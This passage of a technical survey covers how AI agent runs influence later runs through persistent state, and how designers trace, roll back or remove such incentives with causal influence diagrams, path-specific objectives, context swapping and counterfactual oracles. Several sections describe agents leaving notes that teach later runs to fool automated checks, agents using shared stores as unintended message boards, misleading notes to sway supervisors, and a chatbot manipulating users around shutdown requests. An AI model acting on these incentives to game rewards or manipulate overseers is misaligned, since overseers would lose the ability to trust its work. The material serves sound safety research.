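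Retro made no wrong or missed reversals in these four attacks or in Taser's six scenarios. It needed no human help in six of the ten cases. In two others, somebody had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, somebody had to redo work by hand. But on one processor core, Retro slowed programs by 35% to 127% and wrote 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. Repair time depended more on the size of the footprint than on the size of the log. One small repair took 0.3 seconds, or 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger.

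One test of Retro showed how an arbitrary detail can make a footprint look large. The intruder had created an account before the administrator created Alice's, so undoing the attack freed the intruder's user number. When Retro repeated the command that created Alice's account, she would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. Kim and colleagues changed the procedure to try her original number first. Someone tracing agents has to make similar decisions about timestamps, record numbers and file order. These decisions determine what counts as a difference, as the measure and threshold do in a comparison with inaction.

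Like that comparison, re-execution rules out both runs when each wrote the same line, whereas reachability includes both. An engineer can therefore use reachability to list the candidates and re-execution to test them, undoing writes together when they might be duplicates.

### When the readers are language-model agents

Retro's stopping rule relies on programs usually producing the same output from the same input. If the indexing job uses a language model to write its entries, rerunning it may change the wording of all 200. Every reader of those entries then appears to have new input, and re-execution spreads to everything that reachability would include.

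Comparing distributions avoids this, but testing all 40 runs takes 640 repeats if each run is repeated eight times in each of the two worlds, the earlier figure for a three-point change in reward. With a threshold of two standard errors, about two of the 39 unaffected runs will also look changed by chance. Comparing the facts in each index entry, instead of its wording, would reduce both problems by ruling out most runs before anyone repeats them.

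External services are harder still, because an engineer can't rewind a bank or a customer's inbox. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, where whether an action can be undone depends on the action. Some actions change nothing and need no undoing. Others have no exact inverse, but a second action can compensate for them, as a refund does for a purchase. The refund may satisfy the customer, but it doesn't restore the earlier state, since later runs can still read both transactions.

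An engineer can give a repeated run the service's recorded replies only while the run sends the same requests as before, because a new request has no recorded reply. Encrypted logins limited Retro in a similar way. They use new keys each time, so an administrator had to decide what to do.

### Influence that survives a summary

Searching later files for the note's words can miss its influence, because a summary can keep that influence without the words. Wang, Goyal and colleagues demonstrated this in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), using simulated online discussions among GPT-4o mini agents. They ran 200 pairs of discussions. In each pair, they told the first agent to be hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other, and kept everything else the same. Later agents saw a running summary and the message they were replying to.

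A classifier scored each text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Every summary scored below 0.5, so a filter using that common threshold would have passed them all. Yet messages whose writers had read these summaries averaged 0.141 when the discussion began with hostility and 0.001 when it did not.

Some of that difference came from the messages that agents were replying to. When agents saw only the summary, the difference was 0.097, which is evidence that the summary influenced agents by itself. The effect varies greatly between models. In a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.015 even when agents also saw the previous message.

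Filtering worked much better before the text was summarized than after. Rewriting finished summaries that the classifier flagged left a gap of 0.086, while redacting hostile messages before the system stored or summarized them left a gap of 0.0004. The second method also hid the hostile messages from later agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning the summary's source. A dependency graph avoids the need to recognize hostile wording because it records that the summary came from the hostile message, whatever the summary's wording.

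### Provenance and rollback tools for agents

Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine marking and re-execution for agents with saved memories. The agent must record which memories, tool results and earlier claims it used at each step. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the software follows these records to everything that may depend on it. It keeps any claim or plan that also has an unaffected source, removes unsupported material, and repeats only the affected steps that the final answer depends on.

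On 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, the graph-based method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, which had a language model judge what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time. The graph-based method also used 41.8% fewer model calls and kept every sound memory. But when agents used the repaired memories again, the original failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

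Two of the method's rules could leave some of a faulty memory's influence in place. The method keeps a plan if even one of its sources is untouched, including when that source supports the plan's destination but contains nothing about its budget. And the software removes an unsupported derived memory only if it still contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or date. A summary that had lost those details but kept the slant, as in the hostile discussions, would stay.

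Other tools return an agent to an earlier point so that it can try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of previous attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such memories can become outdated, because they may describe changes that the rollback has undone. Its method separates outdated claims from lessons that remain useful. Keeping the lessons helps the agent, but it also deliberately lets the abandoned attempt influence the next one. Anyone measuring the first attempt's footprint would have to delete the lessons too.

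These tools are still unusual. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to persistent state in agents and called rollback "the rarest capability". They found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving state than on controlling or repairing it.

### A test with one open channel

Tracing is much simpler when state can pass between two runs in only one way. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set up such a case in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* to test whether an agent that accepts a user's dubious claim will act on it in a later conversation. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct. The user then asks for a decluttering guide for clients in a new chat, without mentioning this view, and the agent tells the clients to catalog and keep everything.

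Each of the 1,600 tasks had a first chat containing a claim and a second with three neutral questions. Between the chats, the researchers erased the conversation history, temporary tool outputs and cache, so the claim could reach the second chat only through files that the agent had chosen to save. The researchers tested 16 models on two agent frameworks, making 32 combinations.

A second chat counted as a failure if its answers still relied on the claim. The failure rate, averaged over four measures, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Some chats failed without a saved claim because the questions alone sometimes led a model to the same view. Newer models failed less often, but saving the claim still made a large difference. For the latest models in four families, the rates were 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one.

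Because the agents decided what to save, some of the 32.5-point gap may reflect which models and claims were involved. A model that readily agrees with users may both save more claims and fail more often even without them. The gap was 28.4 points among runs of the same task and 25.3 points within the same combination of model and framework. Repeating one task many times with one combination would give a cleaner estimate, because chance differences between the first chats could then affect the second chats only through the saved files.

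Mao and colleagues also tested an intervention with one model, MiniMax-M3. On the Hermes-Agent framework, a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced the save rate from 22.8% to 14.2%. The failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs that saved nothing (30.0%). Since many agents still saved the claim, the instruction probably also made the remaining notes less influential. A smaller share of notes gave the claim more authority than the user had (23.5%, down from 34.1%).

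In another test, the user used two turns to ask the agent to correct or delete its note before the second chat began. Failures fell to 29.9%, although 75.2% of the saved claims were still in the files. A dependency graph would mark any second chat that read one of these files, so only the answers in that chat could show whether the correction had worked.

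## Defining the footprint with causal influence diagrams

Tracing shows what a run changed, but it doesn't distinguish a note that earns run 2 six points from a log file that has no effect on reward. A causal influence diagram does, because it labels rewards as well as files. An engineer can use one to find which later state an agent could gain reward by changing, and which state changes only as a side effect.

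### Decisions, utilities and chance nodes

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, divide the nodes of a causal graph into three types:

- A decision node is a choice that the agent makes. In the note example this is A, whether run 1 writes the note.
- A utility node is a quantity that counts towards the agent's goal, such as R1. If there are several, the agent maximizes their expected sum.
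- A chance node is any other variable, such as F, the presence of the note.

An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. Each chance or utility node has a rule that makes its value depend on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node has no rule until the agent adopts a policy. The arrows cannot form a loop.

The paper borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A plain causal graph describes a system as following physical laws, while an influence diagram describes part of the system as pursuing a goal. Whoever draws an influence diagram has to decide which part to describe this way and what its goal includes.

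Run 1's goal depends on the training rule. If the update after run 1 uses only R1, then R2 is a chance node in run 1's diagram, even though it is a reward for run 2. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses diagrams this way, to represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the true structure of the environment.

### Means to a reward

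The largest set of later state that a diagram identifies is every node downstream of the decision, or reachable from A by a directed path. This set includes F and R2 under any training rule, and it is the set that reachability marks in a log.

A smaller set contains only what the agent could use as a means to reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, say that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on such a variable. To test for one on X, suppose the agent makes its best choice, but X alone takes the value it would have had under some other choice d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d changes the expected utility U:

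E[ U, with X as it would be under d ] ≠ E[ U ].

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through X affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

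The answer in the note example depends on the assumptions. In the last row of the table, run 1 is so long that it has to reread its own note before it finishes, which raises its reward by three points.

| What counts for run 1 | Best choice | Reward | Reward if only F changes | Incentive on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No note | 10 | 10 | No |
| R1 and R2 | Note | 19 | 13 | Yes |
| R1, and run 1 rereads the note | Note | 12 | 9 | Yes |

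The 13 is the total from the earlier case in which run 1 writes the note and somebody deletes it before run 2 starts.

An engineer can rule out an incentive without any of these numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node and X is either on the way or the utility node itself. When only R1 counts toward utility, the path A → F → R2 ends at a chance node, so F is outside the set. If R2 also counts, it becomes a utility node and F is in the set. F is also in the set if only R1 counts but run 1 rereads its note, because this adds an arrow from F to R1.

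The path has to start at the agent's decision because an agent can benefit from many things it cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that under an earlier definition, a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. Similarly, if both rewards counted, run 1 would gain from run 2 having an easier task, but the difficulty of that task is outside the set unless run 1 can change it.

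### Predictable side effects

An agent can change something reliably without gaining anything from the change. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a recommender that shows persuasive videos only because users already like to click on them. The users' opinions shift anyway. Carey calls this an impact incentive. It exists on X, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy satisfies

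E[ δ(X under the optimal policy, X under the baseline policy) ] > c,

where δ is a measure of distance and c is a threshold. The formula resembles the comparison with inaction, but it describes what an optimal agent would have to change, whereas that comparison describes what a particular agent did change.

The sets differ when run 1 rereads its note and only R1 counts. Let F1 be the note's presence while run 1 is working, and let F2 be its presence the next morning. The arrows are A → R1, A → F1, F1 → R1, F1 → F2 and F2 → R2. Suppose run 1 also chooses between two equally good temporary folders, and the baseline is an agent that uses the first folder and never writes a note.

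| Variable | Downstream of the decision | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, the note during run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F2, the note the next morning | Yes | No | Yes |
| R2, run 2's reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which temporary folder run 1 uses | Yes | No | No |

Every optimal agent writes the note for its own use, so run 2 finds it and earns 10 instead of 4. This gain is predictable, but run 1's reward does not depend on it. Some of the message boards at OpenAI began with a similar side effect, when agents noticed a file that another agent had left as a memory for itself. Unlike the note, the choice of temporary folder need not differ from the baseline, because an optimal agent can use the same folder as the baseline agent.

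Missing state can also be a side effect. Suppose run 1 does not reread its note and the baseline is an agent that always documents its repairs. If only R1 counts, every optimal policy omits the note, and run 2 scores six points lower than under the baseline.

The graphical criterion for impact incentives is loose. A diagram allows an impact incentive on X if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if they are not on the same path. Almost any decision affects the agent's own reward, so almost everything downstream of the decision meets the criterion. To distinguish the note from the temporary folder, an engineer needs to know the rewards and the baseline as well as the diagram.

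Carey also points out that penalizing an impact gives the agent an incentive to control it. The penalty adds a utility node with an arrow from the penalized variable, which puts that variable on a path to utility. If a designer penalizes run 1 for changes to the next morning's document, F2 moves from the side effects to the means. The agent then has a reason to manage the document, even if the designer added the penalty only to make it leave the document alone.

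### What the graph can prove

Both criteria have been proved for diagrams with a single decision, variables that each take finitely many values, and independent sources of random variation. Without the required path, the incentive cannot arise under any parameters consistent with the diagram. The presence of the path shows only that some parameters would produce the incentive, and the real ones may not.

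Suppose the note helps with half of the tasks that run 2 might receive and misleads the agent equally badly on the other half. The path from A through F to R2 exists, but changing F leaves the expected reward the same, so there is no instrumental control incentive. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it. The graph also does not show how large an effect is, since an engineer would draw the same arrows for a gain of six points and a gain of 0.06.

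An agent may have an instrumental control incentive on F and still not act on it. If training counts R2 at a tenth of its value, the total reward is 10.4 without the note and 10 with it, so the best policy doesn't write the note. The incentive exists because the reward would rise to 11 if the note appeared without taking any of run 1's time, but that gain is too small to justify the work of writing it.

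Carey discusses definitions of intent that can tell these cases apart. Under one of them, an agent intends X if a policy that does worse than its own would do at least as well if X were certain to turn out as it does under the agent's policy. With both rewards counted in full, writing the note earns 19 and not writing it earns 14. Not writing it would earn 20 if the note were certain to be there anyway, so by this definition Run 1 writes the note in order to have it there.

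When R2 counts for a tenth of its value, the agent leaves the note out, which earns 10.4, while writing it would earn 10. Guaranteeing that the note is absent would lower the reward for the writing policy from 10 to 9.4, so keeping the note out of the document is not the agent's purpose. Guaranteeing that R1 stays at 10 would raise that reward to 11, above the 10.4 for leaving the note out, so the agent's purpose is to save the time it would take to write the note.

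Intent has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, but the diagram has to represent what the agent believes. If an agent does not know that its reward depends on run 2, it cannot intend to raise that reward through the note, even though a correct diagram would contain the path.

### An episode with a place as well as a time

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* proposed using such paths to define the episode itself. The commenter calls X a mediator if it lies on a path from some action A to some reward R, and suggests that an episode is "roughly the convex hull of those mediators". On this view an episode occupies space as well as time. If two files change at the same moment but only one leads to a reward, that file may be inside the episode and the other outside it, a distinction that a time limit can't make.

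The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents. For points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If two points are in the hull, so is everything on the straight line between them.

What lies between two files is less clear. If it is every node on a directed path from one mediator to another, the hull adds no nodes. Suppose X and Y are mediators and a path leads from X through Z to Y. Then a path also leads from the action through X, Z and Y to the reward, so Z was already a mediator.

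The hull does add something if "between" refers to time or physical location. Suppose both rewards count, run 1 starts at ten on Monday, and run 2 ends at ten on Tuesday. The hull in time is the whole 24 hours, including a backup on Monday night that affects neither reward. The hull in space might be the entire document rather than just the lines of the note, or the entire server rather than just the document.

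These additions make the hull easier to use as a boundary. An engineer can snapshot a server or freeze a document for a day, but would struggle to isolate scattered variables. The sealed room in Cohen and colleagues' design has this advantage because its walls and door enclose everything that can affect the reward. But the hull also contains variables that are not mediators, so it is a poor guide to what an agent has reason to influence. The set of mediators alone is a better guide.

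The phrase "some action and some reward" also needs a restriction. If both runs train the same model, R2 is a reward in the training process, and the path A → F → R2 connects an action to it. Read literally, the definition would put the note inside the episode even when only R1 reinforces the actions in run 1. The definition works only if each action is paired with the rewards that can reinforce it, and the engineer has to get that pairing from the training rule.

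### How finely to divide the state

Whether a file counts as inside the episode depends on how the engineer divides it into nodes. When run 1 rereads its own note, a diagram with separate nodes for the file during run 1 (F1) and the next morning (F2) puts only F1 inside the episode. If the file is a single node F, the next morning's copy is inside as well.

Merging nodes can create a path where there was none. Suppose run 1 writes to a log, and the run's score depends on a test file that it cannot edit. If the log and the test file are separate nodes, the arrows A → log and test file → R1 do not connect. If they are merged into one node called "repository", the diagram contains A → repository → R1, and writing to the log appears to be a means to reward. Merging preserves existing paths, so a coarse diagram can include too much but does not leave out an incentive.

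A coarse diagram may also contain a loop. If run 2 reads and edits a document that run 1 wrote, a single node for the document would have arrows both to and from run 2. The engineer has to draw a node for each version instead. A document that ten runs each edit once needs 11 nodes, including one for the original.

Leaving a node out has the opposite effect from merging. An engineer who knows that run 1 helps run 2, but not how, might draw an arrow straight from A to R2. The diagram still shows that run 1 can affect the reward, but the document is missing from the list of mediators, so nobody will think to protect or reset it. A diagram of Yang and colleagues' hospital agents with one node for "memory" would not have shown the separate path through stored code that their text filter missed.

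### Arrows that nobody drew

A missing path rules out an incentive only if the diagram contains every arrow that exists in reality. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but add that designers often know the relevant arrows because those arrows follow from how they built the agent and its objective.

A causal influence diagram is less reassuring for shared persistent state, where many arrows are unintended and easy to omit. OpenAI, for example, did not intend a package store to serve as a message board. A diagram based on SWE-bench Pro's task numbers would show two attempts as separate and omit the arrow that connects them through their shared scoring workspace. Adding one such missing arrow can change the verdict from "no incentive is possible" to "an incentive is possible".

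Engineers can look for missing arrows by placing a marker in one run and trying to read it in another, as Wu and colleagues did. They can also draw an arrow wherever they have not ruled one out, which is safe but soon makes the diagram uninformative. Forty sequential runs that share a store have 780 pairs in which the earlier run might affect the later one. If all their rewards count, almost everything in the store is a mediator.

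Some arrows exist only after certain choices. Suppose run 1 can write its note in either of two documents and leave a link to the one it used, and run 2 follows the link. A fixed diagram needs arrows from both documents to R2, although only one matters in any given history. Carey suggests that a tree of possible histories may describe such situations better, but the graphical criteria do not yet cover trees. Carey adds that engineers with plenty of experimental data may be able to measure the property they care about directly, without the criteria.

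### One decision-maker or two

The diagrams so far contain one decision, but run 2 makes choices too. Suppose that it decides whether to open the document, and that opening it takes no time. The total rewards are:

| | Run 2 opens the document | Run 2 does not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 writes the note | 19 | 13 |
| Run 1 writes nothing | 14 | 14 |

Run 1 has an instrumental control incentive on the note if run 2 opens the document. Otherwise the note makes no difference, so run 1 has no such incentive. Carey illustrates the same dependence with a combination lock whose code is 9-9, where the second dial matters only if the first is set to 9.

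Because of this dependence, Carey defines four versions of each incentive for an agent with several decisions. The incentive may exist under every policy, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. When both rewards count, the incentive on the note exists under every optimal policy, because the best total requires run 2 to open the document, but it does not exist under every policy.

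To see whether all four versions of the incentive can be ruled out at once, the engineer replaces every decision except run 1's with a chance node and looks for the usual path. If there is no path, none of the versions exists, so the criterion can rule incentives out for several decisions as well as for one. If there is a path, the engineer still has to find out what run 2 does.

The other approach that Everitt and colleagues describe is to treat the agent's whole policy as one decision. This seems natural when both runs use the same model, because the same parameters determine what happens in each. But it works only for a single agent, and it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

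The two approaches can disagree about whether the note is in the footprint. A plain policy gradient with separate rewards reinforces run 1's choice with R1 alone, so the right diagram for that choice has R1 as its only utility node, and the note is outside the footprint. Population-based training also compares whole models by their results over many runs. In the diagram for this outer loop, the decision is which model to keep and the rewards of all those runs are utility nodes, so the note is inside the footprint. The number of decision-makers depends on what the training process compares, so a process with both an inner and an outer loop needs both diagrams.

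Carey warns that when one agent observes another's policy and responds strategically, the policies can influence each other through paths missing from the diagram. Suppose the two runs are separate agents, and run 2 learns to share its findings only with the kind of agent that leaves notes. Run 1 would then gain from being that kind of agent, even if no path led from a particular note to R1. Conversely, knowing that the other agent behaves rationally can rule out incentives that the single-agent graph allows. Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives among several agents to future work.

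### Testing where the decisions are

Identifying the decision-maker can be difficult even within one model. Some training methods use two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 19 for writing the note and 14 for not writing it. The actor picks the action with the higher score and writes the note.

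If the actor is the decision-maker and the score is its utility, the only path to utility is from the action to the score. The note is not on that path, because the critic makes its prediction before the note exists. Yet the actor behaves as if the note were on the path, because the critic has learned its scores from how notes affect run 2. If the actor and critic together are one decision-maker with R1 and R2 as its utility, the note is on the path. Carey makes the same point about Q-learning. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, so the choice of diagram doesn't change any harm the system does.

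Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), propose settling such questions by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter therefore changes the rule that connects an action to its results, gives the system a chance to adapt, and checks whether it does.

In the note example, the experimenter could change run 2's tasks so that the note no longer helps, then retrain the model. If run 1 then writes fewer notes, its behavior depended on what the note did for run 2, and a diagram that leaves R2 out of run 1's utility is wrong. This test would reveal the critic's role, because retraining would lower the critic's score for writing the note. If only run 2's habit of opening the document changes, the runs are better described as two decision-makers with separate rewards.

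According to Everitt and colleagues, the approach in *Discovering Agents* shows that a diagram with one decision is good enough when nothing else adapts to the change under study. If run 2 uses a model that receives no more training, it will keep opening the document whether or not run 1 still writes notes, so the engineer can treat run 2 as a chance node. If run 2 is still learning, it may stop opening the document once the notes disappear.

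Carey notes that the experimenter still has to decide which variables in these experiments are ordinary states and which are the rules that govern them. A rule file that tells every agent to read the shared notes could be either, because run 1 can edit it and it also determines how run 2 behaves. Retraining a large model for each change is also expensive, so engineers are more likely to run such tests on small copies.

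### People on the path

Suppose a supervisor reads run 1's note and uses it to choose how much time run 2 gets, which affects run 2's reward. The path is A → F → H → R2, where H is the supervisor's choice. If R2 counts, H is a mediator, and run 1 has a potential incentive to influence it. A misleading note would add as much reward as an honest note that won run 2 the same extra time.

Carey treats a person this way when modelling how an AI system responds to a request to shut down. In one example, a chatbot learns to maximize the time a user spends talking to it. It first chooses whether to manipulate the user, then the user decides whether to ask it to stop, and then it chooses whether to obey. The user's request is a chance node between two decisions by the same system. Carey models the request this way to focus on the AI's choices and to allow for any human behavior, even if irrational.

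An ordinary node responds to its parents by a fixed rule, but a human supervisor learns from experience. They may stop trusting the notes after being misled twice, which would weaken the path, or may start rewarding agents whose notes have been reliable. A fixed rule is a reasonable assumption for one night's work, but not for months of training in which the supervisor sees thousands of notes.

A person's place on the path also matters when they grade run 1 directly. If a grader adds points to R1 because the note looks useful, the note and the grader's judgement are both mediators, but R2 is not, since the grade comes before run 2's result. This matches the exclusion of forecasts from the incentivized episode, although Carlsmith concedes that one could plausibly include later results if the grader predicted them perfectly. The diagram also shows that the agent has reason to influence the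 grader's judgement.

Calling a person's judgement a mediator means that training may reward the agent for changing the person's mind, but it does not make the agent responsible for everything that person decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues reach this conclusion about a recommender rewarded for clicks. The user's opinions after seeing the posts are on a path from the recommender's choices to its reward, but the user's initial opinions are not, because the recommender cannot change them. The designers of such a system want it to respond to people's opinions without having a reason to alter them, so they see the path through the user as a fault to remove.

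## Removing a path from the training objective

A causal influence diagram shows which later state an agent could use as a means to reward. If a designer doesn't want the agent to use some of that state, the designer can remove it from the training objective by calculating the agent's reward as if the agent had left that state alone. The designer's decision about which effects should count toward reward then sets the boundary of the episode. The agent's actions still change the real files, and other runs can still read them, but those changes don't affect the agent's reward.

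### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an environment delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. The paper's main example is what users of a recommender system want and believe. The system's owners may know exactly how much they would pay to save bandwidth, but would struggle to write down which political views its users ought to hold.

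State can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The agent may be able to disable whatever enforces the reward. The law may forbid an agent from aiming at certain results, such as a particular market price. Designers may want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

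The shared document in the note example fits this description. Run 2's reward is a poor measure of how good a note is, since a note about fooling the automatic check earns just as much as a good one. A few lines of text can also change what many later runs do.

### The objective step by step

Let Z be the delicate state, U the sum of the rewards that count, a the action under evaluation and ā a default action. The method has four steps:

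1. The designer marks Z.
2. The designer chooses ā and estimates Z(ā), the value that Z would naturally have taken after it.
3. The training process calculates the reward that a would bring if Z took the value Z(ā) and everything else responded to a.
4. Training favours the action for which this reward is highest on average.

The quantity to maximize is therefore

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ].

This is a nested counterfactual, in which the agent does a but Z takes the value it would have had if the agent had done ā. Subtracting E[ U(ā, Z(ā)) ] gives the path-specific effect, the effect of a on reward along every path that avoids Z. The subtracted term is the same for every a, so it doesn't change which action is best.

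In the note example, Z is F, the default is to write nothing, and the natural value of F is 0. Suppose training credits run 1 with both rewards. If run 1 writes the note, it gets 9 for its own task, but training calculates run 2's reward, R2, as if the note were unwritten, so R2 stays at 4 and the sum is 13. If run 1 writes nothing, the sum is 14. The path-specific effect of writing is therefore −1, so run 1 skips the note, and the actual total falls from 19 to 14. Cutting the path also removes run 1's reason to teach run 2 how to fool the check.

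Removing this path excludes fewer effects than ending the episode with run 1 would. Suppose run 1 can test its repair more thoroughly, which lowers its own reward by one point and raises run 2's by three because the system breaks less often. This effect passes through the system, not the document, so it still counts, and the total reward is 9 + 7 = 16 with thorough testing and 14 without it. Run 1 will therefore test the repair thoroughly and leave no note. If training used R1 alone, run 1 would neither test thoroughly nor leave a note.

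The cut must also cover indirect routes, such as a script started in run 1 that writes the note overnight. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt remove the arrows into Z from the agent's action and from the rest of the state. This leaves no directed path from the decision through Z to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

### Choosing the natural value

There are three ways to set Z(ā). The simplest is a fixed state, such as a snapshot of the document when run 1 starts. A state baseline uses a rule for how the state usually changes, for example that colleagues document half of all repairs. A policy baseline simulates what would have happened under a trusted policy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system. In all three cases, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even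 indirectly, because that would reopen the path.

The natural value doesn't affect run 1's choice about the note alone, because if a colleague would have written the same note with probability p, both of run 1's options gain 6p. But the value of other actions may depend on whether the note is there. Suppose run 1 can give up a point of reward to write a diagnostic script that raises run 2's reward by four, but only if the document explains how to use it. Writing the script then adds 4p − 1 to the calculated reward, which is positive when p is greater than 1/4. An engineer who uses a snapshot of an empty document assumes that p is 0, and so trains run 1 not to write the script even in a team where colleagues nearly always supply the explanation.

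Experiments cannot generally measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step. The difficulty arises when one variable lies on both a path the designer keeps and a path the designer cuts. Suppose thorough testing makes the system more reliable for run 2 and also triggers an automatic entry in the document. The calculation then requires both the thoroughly tested system for run 2 and the document that the less tested system would have produced, which cannot occur together in a single history.

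A simulator can generate the document in one copy of the world and insert it into another, using the same random events in each. An engineer with snapshots of a sandbox can do something close to this, but a live customer database has only one history. As long as the agent can't influence the estimate, an error in it makes the agent less useful but does not restore its incentive to control the delicate state.

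### Ice cream and recommendations

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in two simulations. In the first, the agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The researchers then mark the person's position as delicate and use its current value as the natural one. Each plan is rewarded as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way.

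The researchers also made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, since the person was already in the river, which raised its average reward to 1.43. To check the results, they kept a score, hidden from the agent, that deducted 11 points for each push. The ordinary agent scored −1 on it, and the path-specific agent scored 1, or 0.9 with random actions. An agent trained this way doesn't use the delicate state as a means to an end, but it will take advantage of a change that has already happened. Similarly, run 1 would still read a note that a colleague had left in the document.

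The second simulation was Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, in which users grow more interested in the topics they see and use the service more if they like its recommendations. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good. They removed the path through users' interests from the score that population-based training used to decide which recommenders to copy.

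Interests drifted less with any of the three natural values than without the cut, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted in every version, and a recommender that picked topics at random also caused some drift.

### Moving learners between environments

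Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed two years earlier, needs no estimate of a natural value. It trains N learners in N copies of an environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. At step t, learner i works in copy

(i + t) mod N.

A learner that invests in its surroundings has therefore moved on before the investment pays off, and another learner receives the benefit.

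In the series of runs that can each leave a note for the next, the model that always writes a note earns 9 points per run and the model that never writes earns 4, as long as each model has its own document. An outer loop therefore keeps the writer. If a note helps only the next run and the two models exchange documents after every run, the writer always gets a document with no current note and earns 3, while the other model always gets a fresh note and earns 10. The outer loop then drops the writer.

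In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma between time steps, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners trained without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiments, 10 of 30 settled on cooperation without swapping, and none did with it. Swapping meant that each learner faced the results of another learner's last action, so its own streaks of the same action no longer made cooperating appear to earn more reward.

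In the news recommender, combining the method with population-based training had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for such cases because the copies drift apart, and a learner then needs different behaviour in each one. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the comparison, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased. They also point out that learners eventually return to copies they have already visited, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

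This assumes that the copies don't affect each other. Suppose an engineer moves agents between 20 containers that all mount the same network drive. An agent that writes a note in one container finds it in the next. If nobody else writes notes, the agent's rewards over two runs are 9 and 10, the same as if it had never moved. Moving agents between containers therefore has little effect unless the engineer also gives each container its own storage.

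### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Its answers may still change the world, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy may prefer self-fulfilling answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) remove the path from an answer's effects on the world to the oracle's reward, using a design called the counterfactual oracle.

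After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to erase the answer. Usually it doesn't. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the process does erase the answer, so that nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. If Y is the quantity in question and o is the answer, the reward is

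I × S(Y, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if not. S is a scoring rule such as −(Y − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of Y. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of Y in a world where nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, it influenced investors and customers, so that

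actual profit = 0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × forecast.

A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 if the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on answers that people read, because it kept predicting the profit the company would have made without a forecast. An oracle scored on answers that people read would do better to predict 10.5, since that forecast produces a profit of exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate on those answers, but it has no incentive to move the market.

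Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the questions whose answers are erased as training examples and the others as normal use, with each question assigned at random. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the world model the agent uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

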